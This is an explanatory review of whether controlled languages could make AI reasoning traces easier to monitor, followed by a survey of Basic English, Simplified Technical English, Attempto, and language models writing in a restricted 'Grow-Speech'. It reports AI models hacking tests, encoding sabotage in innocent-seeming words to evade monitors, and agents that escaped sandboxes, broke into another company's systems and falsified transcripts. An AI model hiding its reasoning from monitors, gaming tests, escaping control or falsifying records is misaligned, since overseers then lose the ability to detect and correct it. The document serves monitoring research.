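# Can restricting the vocabulary of AI reasoning traces make them easier to monitor?

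## Reasoning traces, monitors and restricted languages

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model takes in all the text so far, assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A reasoning model writes intermediate steps in this way before it answers or acts. These steps make up its reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought.

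Developers read these traces to find out whether a model is misbehaving, for instance by cheating on a task. Other models do most of the reading, since there is far too much text for people. A controlled language is a version of English with restricted words, word meanings or grammar. Requiring a model to reason in one might make its traces easier to read and harder to hide things in. Or the model might express the same things using different words, leaving the traces no easier to monitor.

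### Why models write long traces, and who reads them

Reasoning models learn their habits through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the attempts that ended correctly more likely. In the basic form of this method, the steps aren't graded, so a trace in which the model tries one approach, spots an error and starts again receives the same reward as a tidy one if both answers are correct. In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Schulz (2025) notes that benchmark scores and trace length rise together under this training. Long traces cost money, which gives developers a reason to penalise length.

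*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for reading the traces. It is a position paper by researchers from most of the large AI developers and several outside institutes. They argue that because the reward ignores the trace, the trace can contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. Models that exploited flaws in their tests have written "Let's hack" in their traces. A monitor is a person or a second model that reads a trace to detect misbehaviour. When a monitor flags something, developers can block the response, substitute a safer action or look more closely.

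In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their closed environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's estimate that its current trace monitor, which was not running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. However, the written record was not fully reliable, because METR, an outside evaluation group, found that the agents had made small-scale falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

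### Why hard tasks force some reasoning into text

Nearly all leading models are transformers, which have a fixed stack of layers. To produce each token, the model passes information up through the stack once, and each layer builds on the results of the layers below it. A result from a high layer can reach a lower layer only through a token that the model writes and the next pass takes in at the bottom. If a calculation has more dependent steps than the stack can perform in one pass, the model must therefore write intermediate results in the trace. Korbak and colleagues compare the trace to working memory.

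They conclude from this that the model must use its trace on sufficiently hard tasks, and that people can by default understand what it writes there. The first claim follows from the architecture. The second depends on the model having learned from human text to use words roughly as people do, and nothing in the architecture prevents it from giving tokens other meanings. A controlled language is an attempt to keep the model using words in their usual meanings, but it cannot make the model write down what it can work out internally.

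A reasoning trace is an incomplete record of a model's computation. The model may write only harmless-looking steps while the incriminating reasoning stays in its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Some dangerous actions also need little reasoning. For these reasons, the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats trace monitoring as one layer of defence among several.

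The share of reasoning that needs text may also be shrinking. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models and some architectural changes improve models' ability to reason without a trace, and that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can raise controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about how to write its trace. OpenAI calls these indicators imperfect, but based on them it expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (September 2026) reports that safety researchers already saw less visible reasoning in OpenAI's Astra model.

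The property at risk is usually called monitorability. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term broadly to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, its outputs and any other evidence. Applied to traces alone, it means how well a monitor can predict relevant properties of a model's behaviour from what the model wrote.

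### Three hopes for a restricted language

Controlled languages are older than computers; Charles Ogden published Basic English in 1930. *Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning* (2019) quotes the computer scientist Tobias Kuhn's definition of a controlled language as a constructed language based on a natural language but "more restrictive concerning lexicon, syntax, and/or semantics". According to *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (2015), some of these languages are inherently ambiguous and others are as precise as formal logic. Which kind would suit a reasoning model depends on the purpose.

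Restricting the language of a trace may leave less room for hidden content. Researchers call reasoning encoded when the model can use it but a reader cannot understand it. Schulz distinguishes three forms. In linguistic drift, the model develops its own dialect. In steganography, it hides a message inside text that looks ordinary. In alien reasoning, it uses concepts so unfamiliar that the reader is like a layperson reading an advanced proof. Limits on words and constructions are most relevant to drift and steganography, because they remove choices that could carry a private meaning, although a longer trace can make up for a smaller vocabulary. They probably do little about alien reasoning, because an unfamiliar concept remains unfamiliar when it is expressed in short, common words.

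Another hope is easier reading for people. This was the purpose of Simplified Technical English, which the aerospace industry developed for its maintenance manuals.

The remaining way a restricted language might help is by letting software check the reasoning. Software can already translate sentences in Attempto Controlled English into first-order logic and draw inferences from them. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that formal languages make reasoning errors mechanically detectable, while ordinary prose obscures them. It adds that a controlled language suited to this kind of checking is effectively a formal language, since it must specify a grammar, a vocabulary and rules of interpretation. A list of easy words supplies only the vocabulary, which is far from enough.

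A small vocabulary alone does not make a reasoning trace readable, as an experiment at IBM shows. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added 64 new tokens, initially meaningless, to a model's vocabulary. They then trained the model to reason in sequences of at most 128 of these tokens. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the eight-billion-parameter version scored 90.8%, against 92.6% for the same model trained to reason in words, and it wrote less than a tenth as much text. But a person reading its reasoning sees a string of arbitrary labels.

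### Four restrictions

Proposals for restricting a trace differ in what they fix.

| Restriction | Rule | What stays free |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | Only listed words may appear | What the words mean and how they combine |
| One meaning per word | Each permitted word keeps one declared sense | Which true or false things the model writes |
| Fixed grammar | Sentences follow a limited set of patterns | The senses of the words in the patterns |
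| Fixed step names | Each step carries a label from a short list | Everything under the label |

A list of permitted words doesn't stop a model from using those words in unusual senses. A sense restriction, which allows each word only one meaning, would prohibit this. Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* describes real traces in which "watchers" apparently means human overseers and "fudge" means sabotage. A filter that checks only spelling would accept both words if they were on its list. To address this, the *Go-Speech Specification*, a controlled English intended partly for auditing language models, combines a fixed word bank with meanings that the writer declares in the passage. Software can check the words by lookup, but checking whether a model has kept to a declared meaning requires a reader to interpret the text, and that reader can be fooled.

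### Five ways to impose them

The easiest method is to tell the model to restrict its vocabulary. *Investigating encoded reasoning in LLMs* describes prompting frontier models to reason in short words, in a small vocabulary or in numbers only. Models are bad at following such instructions in their reasoning traces. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, complied 2.7% of the time in its traces and 61.9% in its final answers.

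A token mask guarantees that a model uses only permitted tokens. At each step, the software sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. Ramji and colleagues used such a mask to restrict their model to its 64 tokens. However, a mask doesn't control what the model uses the permitted tokens to mean.

Fine-tuning on examples means preparing traces in the desired language and training the model to imitate them. A person or another model must first write good reasoning in that language.

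Developers can also enforce a restriction by rewarding or penalizing the trace during reinforcement learning, but the argument for monitoring depends on leaving the trace ungraded. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers, all else equal, not to train traces to "look nice". West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, found a way to apply pressure without grading the wording. During training, a weaker model with fixed weights took over at random points in the solution, and the stronger model earned its reward only if the joint solution was correct. The share of the stronger model's solutions that used its private arithmetic notation fell from 99% to zero within 20 training updates. The method doesn't require a definition of intelligibility, which West and colleagues consider hard to put into rules in advance. But they tested whether a weaker model could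 continue the text, which doesn't show that a monitor could catch cheating.

Finally, a separate model can translate the finished trace into the controlled language. This doesn't reduce the reasoning model's accuracy, because its reasoning is unchanged, but it also doesn't constrain that reasoning unless the model has to produce its answer from the translation. The translator may also remove odd wording that should have raised concern.

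### The expectation that meaning moves elsewhere

The main argument against restricting the vocabulary of reasoning traces is that a model will still write the thoughts it needs through substitution, which means expressing a forbidden word's meaning with permitted words or constructions. Schulz expects the result to depend on the rule: a penalty on particular topics may push a model towards its own dialect for those topics, while a penalty on everything suspicious or incomprehensible may push it towards steganography. Some evidence supports the concern. The abstract of *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* cites earlier findings that banning mention of a specific kind of cheating leads models to obscure it.

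Substitution can be harmless. A model that may not write "chromosome" and instead writes about the strands that carry genes has hidden nothing. *CoT control the word disappears but the thought does not* even treats such closeness to the forbidden concept as reassuring, because it suggests that the model cannot easily remove the concept from its trace. Substitution is dangerous when the model can use the substitute but the monitor cannot follow it. Skill at following style rules also does not seem to be a warning sign in itself. Across twelve models, *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found that the ability to adopt a style or add content on request was mostly associated with higher monitorability, whereas the ability to suppress content was sometimes associated with lower monitorability.

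A fair test would take two copies of one model and train only one to reason in the controlled language. If both stay about equally accurate and a monitor catches more misbehaviour in the restricted copy, including when that copy benefits from hiding it, the restriction works. If the restricted copy stays accurate and obeys every rule, but the monitor catches no more misbehaviour than in the other copy, the reasoning is probably being carried by something other than the ordinary meaning of the words. A large loss of accuracy would make the test inconclusive, because the restricted copy may no longer be doing the reasoning at all.

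Researchers could score such a test with existing methods. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes intervention evaluations, in which researchers change something in the model's environment and check whether a monitor can tell from the trace why the behaviour changed. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, instead have a model grade the trace's legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the same answer).

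### The state of direct evidence

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that trains a model to reason in a controlled language and then measures how well monitors perform.

The closest work to a restricted reasoning language restricts only the names of steps. In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained two small models to put three markers into otherwise ordinary traces: one before the current best answer whenever that answer changed, one to signal that the model would go on reasoning, and one to signal that it would stop. To make the training examples, they cut existing traces off at each step, forced the model to answer immediately, and inserted those answers into the text. Fine-tuning on these examples taught the models to use the markers after prompting and reinforcement learning had failed, and accuracy stayed level or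 rose.

They then tested monitors in a grid game where the player must avoid hazards. A language model that judged whether stretches of reasoning led to safe or unsafe actions remained unreliable. At the end of training, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 60% on traces with markers and 48% on plain ones, and both scores had swung widely during training. A simple rule-based program did far better. It used the markers to find each proposed action, checked the action against rules drawn from earlier games, and used the last safe proposal when the player chose an unsafe action. The program raised the success rate from 46% to 96%, while markers alone left it at 46%.

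This is good evidence that machine checking can work, at least where a proposed action is short and can be checked against a rule. It is weak evidence that restricted traces are easier to read and no evidence about hidden content, because the prose between the markers was unrestricted and the models had no reason to conceal anything.

Any restricted language would also have to improve on training that aims to make traces easier to monitor without limiting their vocabulary. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) compares three ways to do this: fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's outputs. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward a trace for how much it reveals about the output beyond what the prompt reveals. For each prompt, they sample several traces and compare the probability of an output given its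 own trace with its average probability across all of them. A trace earns a high reward if it makes its own output much more likely than the others do. That reward alone would permit a private code, so they add a penalty when the model changes which outputs follow from a given trace. In effect, the penalty discourages the model from giving old words new meanings, as a sense restriction is meant to do, but without requiring a dictionary.

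The researchers tried this on a coding model that they had deliberately trained to cheat on tests and conceal it. The share of cheating attempts that a monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the penalty, the monitor caught 54.5% but also flagged a fifth of honest solutions. Cheating itself fell from 86.3% of attempts to 26.6%, mostly because the model shifted to traces that already led to correct code, so only part of the gain came from better disclosure and the rest came from better behaviour. The models in these recovery experiments had deliberately implanted faults, and it is still unknown whether the method helps with faults that arise on their own in stronger models.

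## Controlled English written by people

People have been writing in restricted versions of English for almost a century, and three of these versions restrict it in quite different ways. Basic English limits the number of words, Simplified Technical English limits what each word may mean, and Attempto Controlled English limits the grammar so strictly that software can translate every sentence into logic. All three have a long enough record to show what happens to meaning when designers remove words or constructions.

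### Basic English and its 850 words

Charles Ogden wanted a second language for the whole world, with a vocabulary small enough to print on the back of a sheet of notepaper. *Basic English* divides its 850 words into 400 general nouns, 200 names of things that can be pictured, 150 adjectives, and 100 words that hold sentences together, such as verbs and prepositions. Ogden claimed that the 850 words do "all the essential work of 20,000". Scientists could add 100 words for general science and 50 for their own field.

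Ogden cut verbs most drastically. *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages*, by Tobias Kuhn, lists only 18, including "put", "take", "get", "go" and "make". (Ogden counted sixteen, probably leaving out "may" and "will".) He thought English could manage with so few because most verbs are short for a simpler verb plus a direction or an object. "Enter" becomes "go into", "disembark" becomes "get off a ship", "insert" becomes "put in", and the verb "move" becomes "give a move".

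The meaning of a phrase can't always be worked out from the words in it. One of the sample sentences in Kuhn's survey is about a cameraman who tries to film some society women before they "got their hats off" and who "did not get off the ship" until the police had questioned him. "Get off" means "remove" in one clause and "disembark" in the next. A reader who knows "get" and "off" can probably work out both. "Go off", said of a bomb, is harder, because neither word has anything to do with exploding. *To What Extent Does Text Simplification Entail a More Optimized Comprehension* (Jahchan, Condamines and Cannesson, 2016) quotes a 1944 parody of Basic English by the readability researcher Rudolf Flesch, in which Churchill has to describe a bomber as an aeroplane that drops hollow balls full of a substance "with a tendency to go off with a loud noise".

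Ogden listed the necessary idioms in a companion book and conceded that writers could not conveniently avoid some of them. The count of 850 words excludes these idioms, which learners must also master. It also excludes the pairings of verbs with directions. Ogden's sixteen verbs and twenty words for directions make 320 possible pairs, some of which are unused in English and others of which have several senses. The 850 are also only root words, from which writers may form plurals, compounds and other derivatives.

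This kind of substitution is harmless, because Ogden's writers had no wish to hide anything and readers who knew English could follow them. Still, Basic English reduced the vocabulary far more than it reduced what writers could express. Kuhn judges that a writer can treat any topic in it with a natural flow, although he also finds it definitely more precise than full English.

Banning a single word can change the content of a sentence as well as its wording. E-Prime, which dates from 1965, is English without any form of the verb "to be". Its proponents believe that careless use of the verb leads to careless thinking. One of their examples replaces "We do this because it is right" with a sentence in which the speakers "sincerely desire to minimize the discrepancies" between their actions and their stated ideals. This replaces a claim that the action is right with a claim about what the speakers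 want. E-Prime's supporters may consider that an improvement, but the second sentence is not a paraphrase of the first. Kuhn rates E-Prime no more precise than ordinary English, because "to be" is not among the hardest problems for software that processes language. He also considers it no simpler, because words such as "become" and "exist" can usually replace the missing verb.

### Simplified Technical English and the meanings of words

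In 1979 European airlines asked aircraft manufacturers for a common way of writing maintenance manuals. Some manuals were in American English and some in British English, and the authors at several companies, like many of the mechanics, were not native English speakers. In 1986 the industry released the first version of what is now ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English. The current version, Issue 9 (January 2025), has 53 writing rules and a dictionary of about 900 approved words, according to ASD, the European aerospace and defence association that owns the standard. The dictionary also lists about 1,200 unapproved words with suggested alternatives.

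The approved vocabulary is about as large as Ogden's, but each approved word generally has one meaning and one part of speech. STEMG, the group that maintains the standard, gives examples in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. "Fall" means to move down by the force of gravity, so a writer can say that a tool falls but not that a price or a pressure does. "About" means "concerned with" and never "approximately". "Check" is only a noun, so "check the lights" becomes "do a check of the lights". Where English has several synonyms, the dictionary approves one, so "start" replaces "begin", "commence" and "initiate". An earlier edition, ASD's *Simplified Technical English* (2017), restricts "follow" to "come after", so a writer can use it for following green lights to a staircase but needs "obey" for safety instructions.

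These restrictions make some sentences longer. "Test the system for leaks" is not permitted, because "test" is only a noun, so the five-word instruction becomes the eight-word "Do a test for leaks in the system". Other rules limit instructions to 20 words per sentence and descriptions to 25, though a hyphenated word counts as one word, and so does any text in parentheses. *Term checker rules for ASD-STE100 issue 9*, which documents a program for checking texts against the standard, summarises many of the remaining rules. Writers put one instruction in each sentence unless two actions happen at once, and they string together no more than three nouns. They may not use semicolons, phrasal verbs (which Basic English relies on) or, mostly, verbs ending in "-ing".

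Short sentences can also lose the connection between two ideas. Wang and Friginal (2025), in *From Tradition to Innovation*, studied 8.2 million words of maintenance manuals for two generations of an airliner and rewrote some of the sentences to see how software would score them. One original, at 22 words, is two words over the limit for an instruction. It tells the mechanic to do the next step "if you think there will be a hard freeze" and the tyres will freeze to the ground. Their rewritten version splits the condition into two sentences, each beginning with "If" and ending with the same instruction. The software rated the split version's grammar 68 percentile points simpler, but that version calls for the step when either condition is likely, whereas the original requires both. A careful writer could have shortened the sentence without this error. Still, enforcing a length limit on reasoning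 could cause the same error, and reasoning depends a good deal on which conditions belong together.

The standard's core dictionary of 900 words is too small to describe an aircraft, so writers may add their own technical nouns and technical verbs. The standard defines these terms by category, such as the names of materials, rather than listing them in the dictionary, and companies take them from engineering drawings, glossaries and terminology databases. An unapproved word is allowed when it is part of a technical noun. Issue 9 of the standard added categories. Zambrini, in *ASD-STE100 Issue 9*, mentions ones for law and regulations and for animals, plants and other forms of life. Writers must use the same technical noun for the same thing every time and may not use it as a verb. A manual's vocabulary is therefore the core dictionary plus as many technical terms as the company needs.

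A controlled language for reasoning traces would need a similar exception for technical terms if models were to reason about chemistry or computer code. This exception would also be the easiest way for private terms to enter the traces. At an aircraft company, an engineer has usually named a part before a writer mentions it, and other people can look up the name. If a model coins a term halfway through a problem, readers have no glossary to consult, which is presumably why Go-Speech requires writers to state what their terms mean in the passage itself.

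### Keeping writers to the rules

Approved meanings are as hard for software to check here as declared meanings are in Go-Speech. *Grammatical and semantic analysis of texts*, written by the checking program's makers, acknowledges that the program usually cannot identify the meaning of a term and cannot analyse more than one sentence at a time. The makers' rule summary includes the sentence "Remove your gear from the work area". The program accepts it because "gear" is an approved technical noun, even though the writer means tools and belongings. A human editor therefore has to enforce the restriction on senses, which is the main difference between this language and Basic English. A language model could do better than the older program, and the maintenance group is looking into AI tools for checking texts.

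The dictionary also needs constant work. In *Lexical Management in a Controlled Dictionary*, Zambrini and Chiarello, who belong to the group that maintains the standard, compared about 700 entries, those beginning with A, B or C, across thirteen editions from 1986 to 2025. They found that 65–75% of entries had not changed substantially and that editors had refined the definitions of another 15–25%. When editors removed a word, they tended to move its meaning to fewer, more tightly defined entries. Over the years they narrowed "apply" to concrete actions on physical parts. "Activate" stayed on the unapproved list for almost four decades, until Issue 9 admitted it with a restricted use. Keeping the dictionary this stable took more than 90 meetings of people who know how mechanics misread things.

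Caterpillar, the construction machinery maker, had tried something similar earlier. It introduced Caterpillar Fundamental English in 1971, hoping to avoid translating more than 20,000 publications for readers of over 50 languages. The language had 800 to 1,000 words, each with one defined meaning, so "right" meant only the opposite of "left". Many of the definitions were still broad, and readers had to work out the exact sense from context. The language's ten grammar rules included "Avoid long and complicated sentences" and "Avoid too many subjects in one sentence". Nobody can check rules like these consistently, and Kuhn reports that Caterpillar dropped the language in 1982 partly because it could not enforce the guidelines. The company made enforceability a requirement for its next controlled language.

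Engineers have used Ford's Standard Language since 1990 to write assembly instructions such as "APPLY GREASE TO RUBBER O-RING AND CORE OPENING". Every sentence is a command that begins with its main verb, and a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, rejects anything that doesn't comply. This enforcement lets other software work out from the accepted instructions which parts the job needs and how long the labour will take. The language can't express general rules, but instructions for a subject as narrow as car assembly don't need them.

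### Attempto Controlled English and its translation into logic

Researchers first presented Attempto Controlled English in 1996 as a language for software specifications. Its grammar lets a program translate each text into first-order logic, a formal language for describing things, their properties and their relations. A simpler example is a much smaller language that the computer scientist John Sowa adapted from Aristotle. It has four sentence patterns, one of which is "Every A is a B". This translates to ∀x (A(x) → B(x)), which means that if anything is an A, it is also a B. The other patterns translate just as directly, so a few lines are enough to define the whole language.

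Attempto allows much richer sentences. One example from Kuhn's survey is "A customer owns a card that is invalid or that is damaged." Its content in logical notation is:

∃x ∃y (customer(x) ∧ card(y) ∧ owns(x, y) ∧ (invalid(y) ∨ damaged(y)))

The symbol ∃ means "there is", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". So the formula means that there is a customer x who owns a card y, and y is invalid or damaged or both. Given this formula and a rule that no customer with a damaged card may withdraw money, a program can work out which conclusions follow.

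The repeated "that" in the example is there for a reason. Take the sentence "A customer owns a dog that is old and needs a doctor." In ordinary English either the customer or the dog might need the doctor, and a reader would guess from context. Attempto has a fixed rule. Without a second "that", the verb after "and" goes back to the subject of the main clause, so the customer needs the doctor. In logic:

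∃x ∃y ∃z (customer(x) ∧ dog(y) ∧ owns(x, y) ∧ old(y) ∧ doctor(z) ∧ needs(x, z))

A writer who means that the dog needs the doctor has to write "a dog that is old and that needs a doctor". The final part of the formula is then needs(y, z). The program applies the rule regardless of which reading is more plausible, so the writer has to choose the wording that gives the intended result.

This removes the ambiguity for the program, but a person who hasn't learned the rule may still read the first sentence as being about a sick dog. Kuhn notes that many inferences involving plurals or verbs such as "can" and "must" require further assumptions that the language does not supply. The formula also doesn't specify what the symbols "customer", "card" and "owns" refer to, so a fixed grammar still needs a restriction on word senses.

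Another system from the 1990s, Drafter-II, produced instructions for word processors and diary managers. Users started from a stub such as "Schedule this event by applying this method" and chose what to put in each gap. A finished text could have several grammatical readings. The software's record of the user's choices identified the intended one, but a person with only the printed text did not have that record. Someone monitoring a reasoning trace is in much the same position, since the model may be using a sentence in a specific sense that can't be determined from the words alone.

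### The trade-off between precision and range

Kuhn's survey covers 100 controlled languages based on English and rates each on four scales from 1 to 5. Precision is how far the meaning can be recovered from the text alone. Expressiveness is the range of things the language can state. Naturalness is how much the language reads like normal English. Simplicity is how short an exact and complete description of the language would be, leaving out the vocabulary, not how easy the language is to read. Ordinary English scores lowest on simplicity because nobody can write such a description.

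| Language | Precision | Expressiveness | Naturalness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Basic English | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Simplified Technical English | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| US air traffic control phraseology | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ford's Standard Language | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Attempto Controlled English | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Sowa's four sentence patterns | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
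| Propositional logic | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Across the hundred languages, the more precise ones tend to be simpler, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on a scale from −1 to 1. They also tend to be less expressive (−0.66) and less natural (−0.67). These correlations cover only languages that people happened to build, and Kuhn assigned the ratings himself, with a best guess where information was short, so they don't prove that a better combination is impossible. In his full table, no language with full expressiveness scores above 2 for precision, so every language precise enough for reliable automatic interpretation can express only part of what English can.

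Reasoning models work on almost anything, so this loss would matter more to their developers than it did to Ford. Air traffic controllers avoid it by using more than 300 fixed sentence patterns and switching to plain English when no pattern fits. If a model were under pressure to hide something, letting it switch to plain English would defeat the purpose of the restriction, unless the monitor examined each switch more closely.

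Kuhn's figures also suggest that one language may not serve both human readers and logic software well. Designers built 45 of the hundred languages to be easier for people to understand, and only three of those were also meant for formal representation. Ford's is one of the three, but Attempto is not. Kuhn finds that Attempto's individual sentences are natural but longer texts in it don't flow, which could be a problem for reasoning traces, since they can run to many pages.

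The ratings put Basic English and Simplified Technical English in the same class on all four scales, even though Simplified Technical English restricts meanings much more tightly. The scales are coarse, and Kuhn warns that two languages in the same class can differ more than two in neighbouring classes. Only tests on readers can show whether restricting meanings makes a text easier to understand.

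### Trials with readers

Boeing sponsored the best-documented trial in the 1990s, when the aerospace standard was still called Simplified English. *Issues in Conducting Empirical Evaluations of Controlled Languages* (Holmback, Shubert and Spyridakis, 1996) describes the trial. Each of 130 engineering students received one of two real maintenance procedures, either in an older version or in a Simplified English version that Boeing's writers had produced as part of their normal work. The students had 30 minutes to read the document and answer 20 questions about its content, indicating where in the document they had found each answer.

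The students who read Simplified English did significantly better on both parts for one procedure, but there was no significant difference for the other. The researchers had meant the procedures to be equally hard, but later found that the one with the gain was more complicated. On that procedure, Simplified English helped both native and non-native speakers of English. The non-native speakers seemed to benefit more, although the groups were too unequal in size to test that difference statistically. Simplified English saved no time on either procedure, perhaps because the students had no reason to hurry.

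Holmback and colleagues wrote their questions about the passages where the two versions differed. This was a reasonable way to detect an effect of the language, but it probably makes the effect look larger than it would be for a whole document. They also note that they compared Simplified English with Boeing's older manuals, not with the best technical writing. Some of the gain could have come from good editing of any kind.

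In *Simplified English for aircraft workcards* (1996), Chervak, Drury and Ouellette gave 175 working aircraft technicians a comprehension test on workcards, the instruction sheets for individual maintenance jobs. The sixteen cards varied in difficulty, language and page layout. Simplified English improved comprehension, particularly on difficult cards and for non-native speakers, while layout made no difference. Holmback and colleagues report that Simplified English had no significant effect on accuracy on the easy cards, and that very few of the technicians were non-native speakers.

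In two studies of non-native speakers alone, comprehension was higher overall with Simplified English, but the difference was not statistically significant. Such studies should show the benefit most clearly if it is largest for non-native speakers. Eckert (1997), in *The use of Simplified English to improve task comprehension*, tested 148 students, mechanics and instructors at Mexican aviation schools. Stewart (1998), in *Effect of AECMA simplified English on the comprehension of aircraft maintenance procedures*, tested 41 students from 21 countries at a technical school in British Columbia. Her data suggested that weaker readers gained more than stronger ones. Her study split its participants into two groups and could easily have missed a moderate effect, but Eckert's sample was larger than the Boeing trial's.

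Jahchan and colleagues reviewed five trials from this period and found a significant general gain in two, the Boeing trial and the one with working technicians. None of the five found that Simplified English made readers faster or that it did harm. When translators worked from the same Boeing procedures, fifteen Spanish speakers produced more accurate translations from the Simplified English versions, while seventeen Chinese speakers showed no significant difference.

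Chervak and Drury tested how well people carry out instructions, which a comprehension test doesn't measure. Experienced and inexperienced participants did an easy and a difficult task on a small engine, following instructions in the original wording, in Simplified English or in a hybrid version. They made fewer errors with Simplified English and more with the hybrid. The benefit of Simplified English did not depend on task difficulty or experience, unlike in the comprehension trials. The experiment did not establish why the hybrid led to more errors, but a text that follows the rules only in places may encourage readers to expect a consistency that isn't there.

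Cutting words is not enough to make a text clear. In a 1976 experiment at NASA that Jahchan and colleagues describe, Carol Simpson played pilots synthesised spoken warnings, some with only two words, such as "fuel low", and others in whole sentences, such as "The fuel pressure is low". The pilots responded about a second sooner to the sentences, even though the sentences took longer to play, and found the key words in them about 20 percent more intelligible. The sentence in this example also includes the word "pressure", so pilots can't mistake it for a warning about an empty tank. Reasoning traces that a developer has shortened to save money may be harder to understand in the same way as the two-word warnings.

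Together, the trials suggest that restricting words and their meanings can help people understand difficult instructions but rarely helps much with easy ones. This is mildly encouraging for reasoning traces, since the most important ones are likely to be long and difficult. But most readers of traces are language models, which have no trouble with rare English words, so replacing "commence" with "start", which helps a mechanic, is unlikely to help them. Limiting each word to one meaning might help, because models can also mistake which sense of a word is meant.

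### What changes when the writer is a model

Simplified Technical English is a better starting point than Basic English for a restricted trace language. Its dictionary defines its words, its rule against phrasal verbs closes the largest gap in Ogden's scheme, and its technical terms come from sources outside the text. Attempto's fixed rules for interpreting sentences would be worth adding where software has to check the steps. Caterpillar's experience suggests leaving out any rule that a checker cannot apply consistently.

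All of these designs depend on the writer. STEMG advises that people who write in Simplified Technical English should have an advanced command of ordinary English and a good technical knowledge of the equipment. They need both to tell whether the approved wording still says what they mean. Without that care, a simple sentence can leave things out. Jahchan and colleagues give an example from the Plain English Campaign, which turned a sentence about "high-quality learning environments" and the ongoing learning process into "Children need good schools if they are to learn properly". The new sentence is much easier to read, but it no longer covers universities, tutoring or teaching at home. Comprehension trials measure what work on reasoning traces calls legibility, but they usually won't catch a loss of coverage like this one, because the researchers choose pairs of texts with nearly the same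 content.

The texts also covered narrow subjects. A maintenance procedure has a known purpose, and the mechanic can check each sentence against the equipment. STEMG does not intend Simplified Technical English for general writing. A reasoning trace may move from arithmetic to a guess about what the user wants, and often nothing outside the text shows whether the trace reflects the model's actual reasoning.

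The people who wrote the manuals mainly wanted mechanics to understand them. If they used "gear" in the wrong sense, it was by accident, and an editor who noticed could ask what they meant. A model that benefits from concealing something might deliberately use an approved word in an unapproved sense, coin a technical noun, or choose a phrase whose meaning the word list doesn't fix. None of the trials with mechanics and students tested for deliberate concealment. A trial closer to monitoring would give some of the writers a reason to hide a fault in a procedure, then measure whether readers found it more often in the controlled version.

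## Language models writing from a list of 996 words

In May 2026 the pseudonymous writer Gwern asked several language models to write in a controlled English where they had to define long words before using them. Even with nothing to hide, the models avoided many definitions by choosing short words that made the text harder to follow. Gwern then had two of the models design a stricter language, Go-Speech, which starts from a list of 996 words.

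### Grow-Speech and its free short words

The original rule came from *Growing a Language*, a 1998 lecture in which the computer scientist Guy Steele began with words of one syllable and defined each longer word before he used it. He explained "woman" using "man", then defined a person as "a woman or a man". He could then describe a machine as a thing that does a task with little or no help from a person.

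Gwern named this format Grow-Speech and wrote it up with GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 as the *Grow-Speech Specification* (2026). A definition usually takes the form "By X I mean ...", and everything after "mean" must use words that are already available. Once a word is available, so are its plurals and tenses, but related words are not, so a writer who has defined "nation" must still define "national". The specification also advises writers to paraphrase any long word that they would use fewer than four times, which gives a model a reason to avoid definitions.

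Gwern tried the format on a children's introduction to reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Grade-Schoolers* (2026) includes the prompt and four of the drafts. The prompt told the models to explain each topic in academic English, then in ordinary English, then for a five-year-old, and finally to turn the simplest version into Grow-Speech. The models therefore used unrestricted language to work out what to say and then translated it, so the case tests restricted writing and is only indirect evidence about restricted reasoning.

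None of the four drafts kept to the one-syllable rule. DeepSeek's used "tiny" in its first definition and also defined "win" and "loss", which needed no definition because they have one syllable. Gemini expressed near certainty about its draft's "strict 1-syllable bounds", but the draft included "over". Claude's included "kitchen". GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude combined the drafts and Gwern lightly copyedited the result, but the published text still explains a table as something like a "calendar". A program with a pronouncing dictionary could have caught all these errors.

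### Short words that made the text harder

The more serious problems came from words that were on the list. The published text, *Try, Score, Change* (2026), covers a learning method called REINFORCE, which makes a model more likely to repeat the moves it made in games that went well. The text defines it as a rule that "makes moves in runs that beat a base more apt". The sentence doesn't explain its terms, so a reader has to work out that "apt" means likely, a "run" is one whole game, and the "base" is a score to compare the game with.

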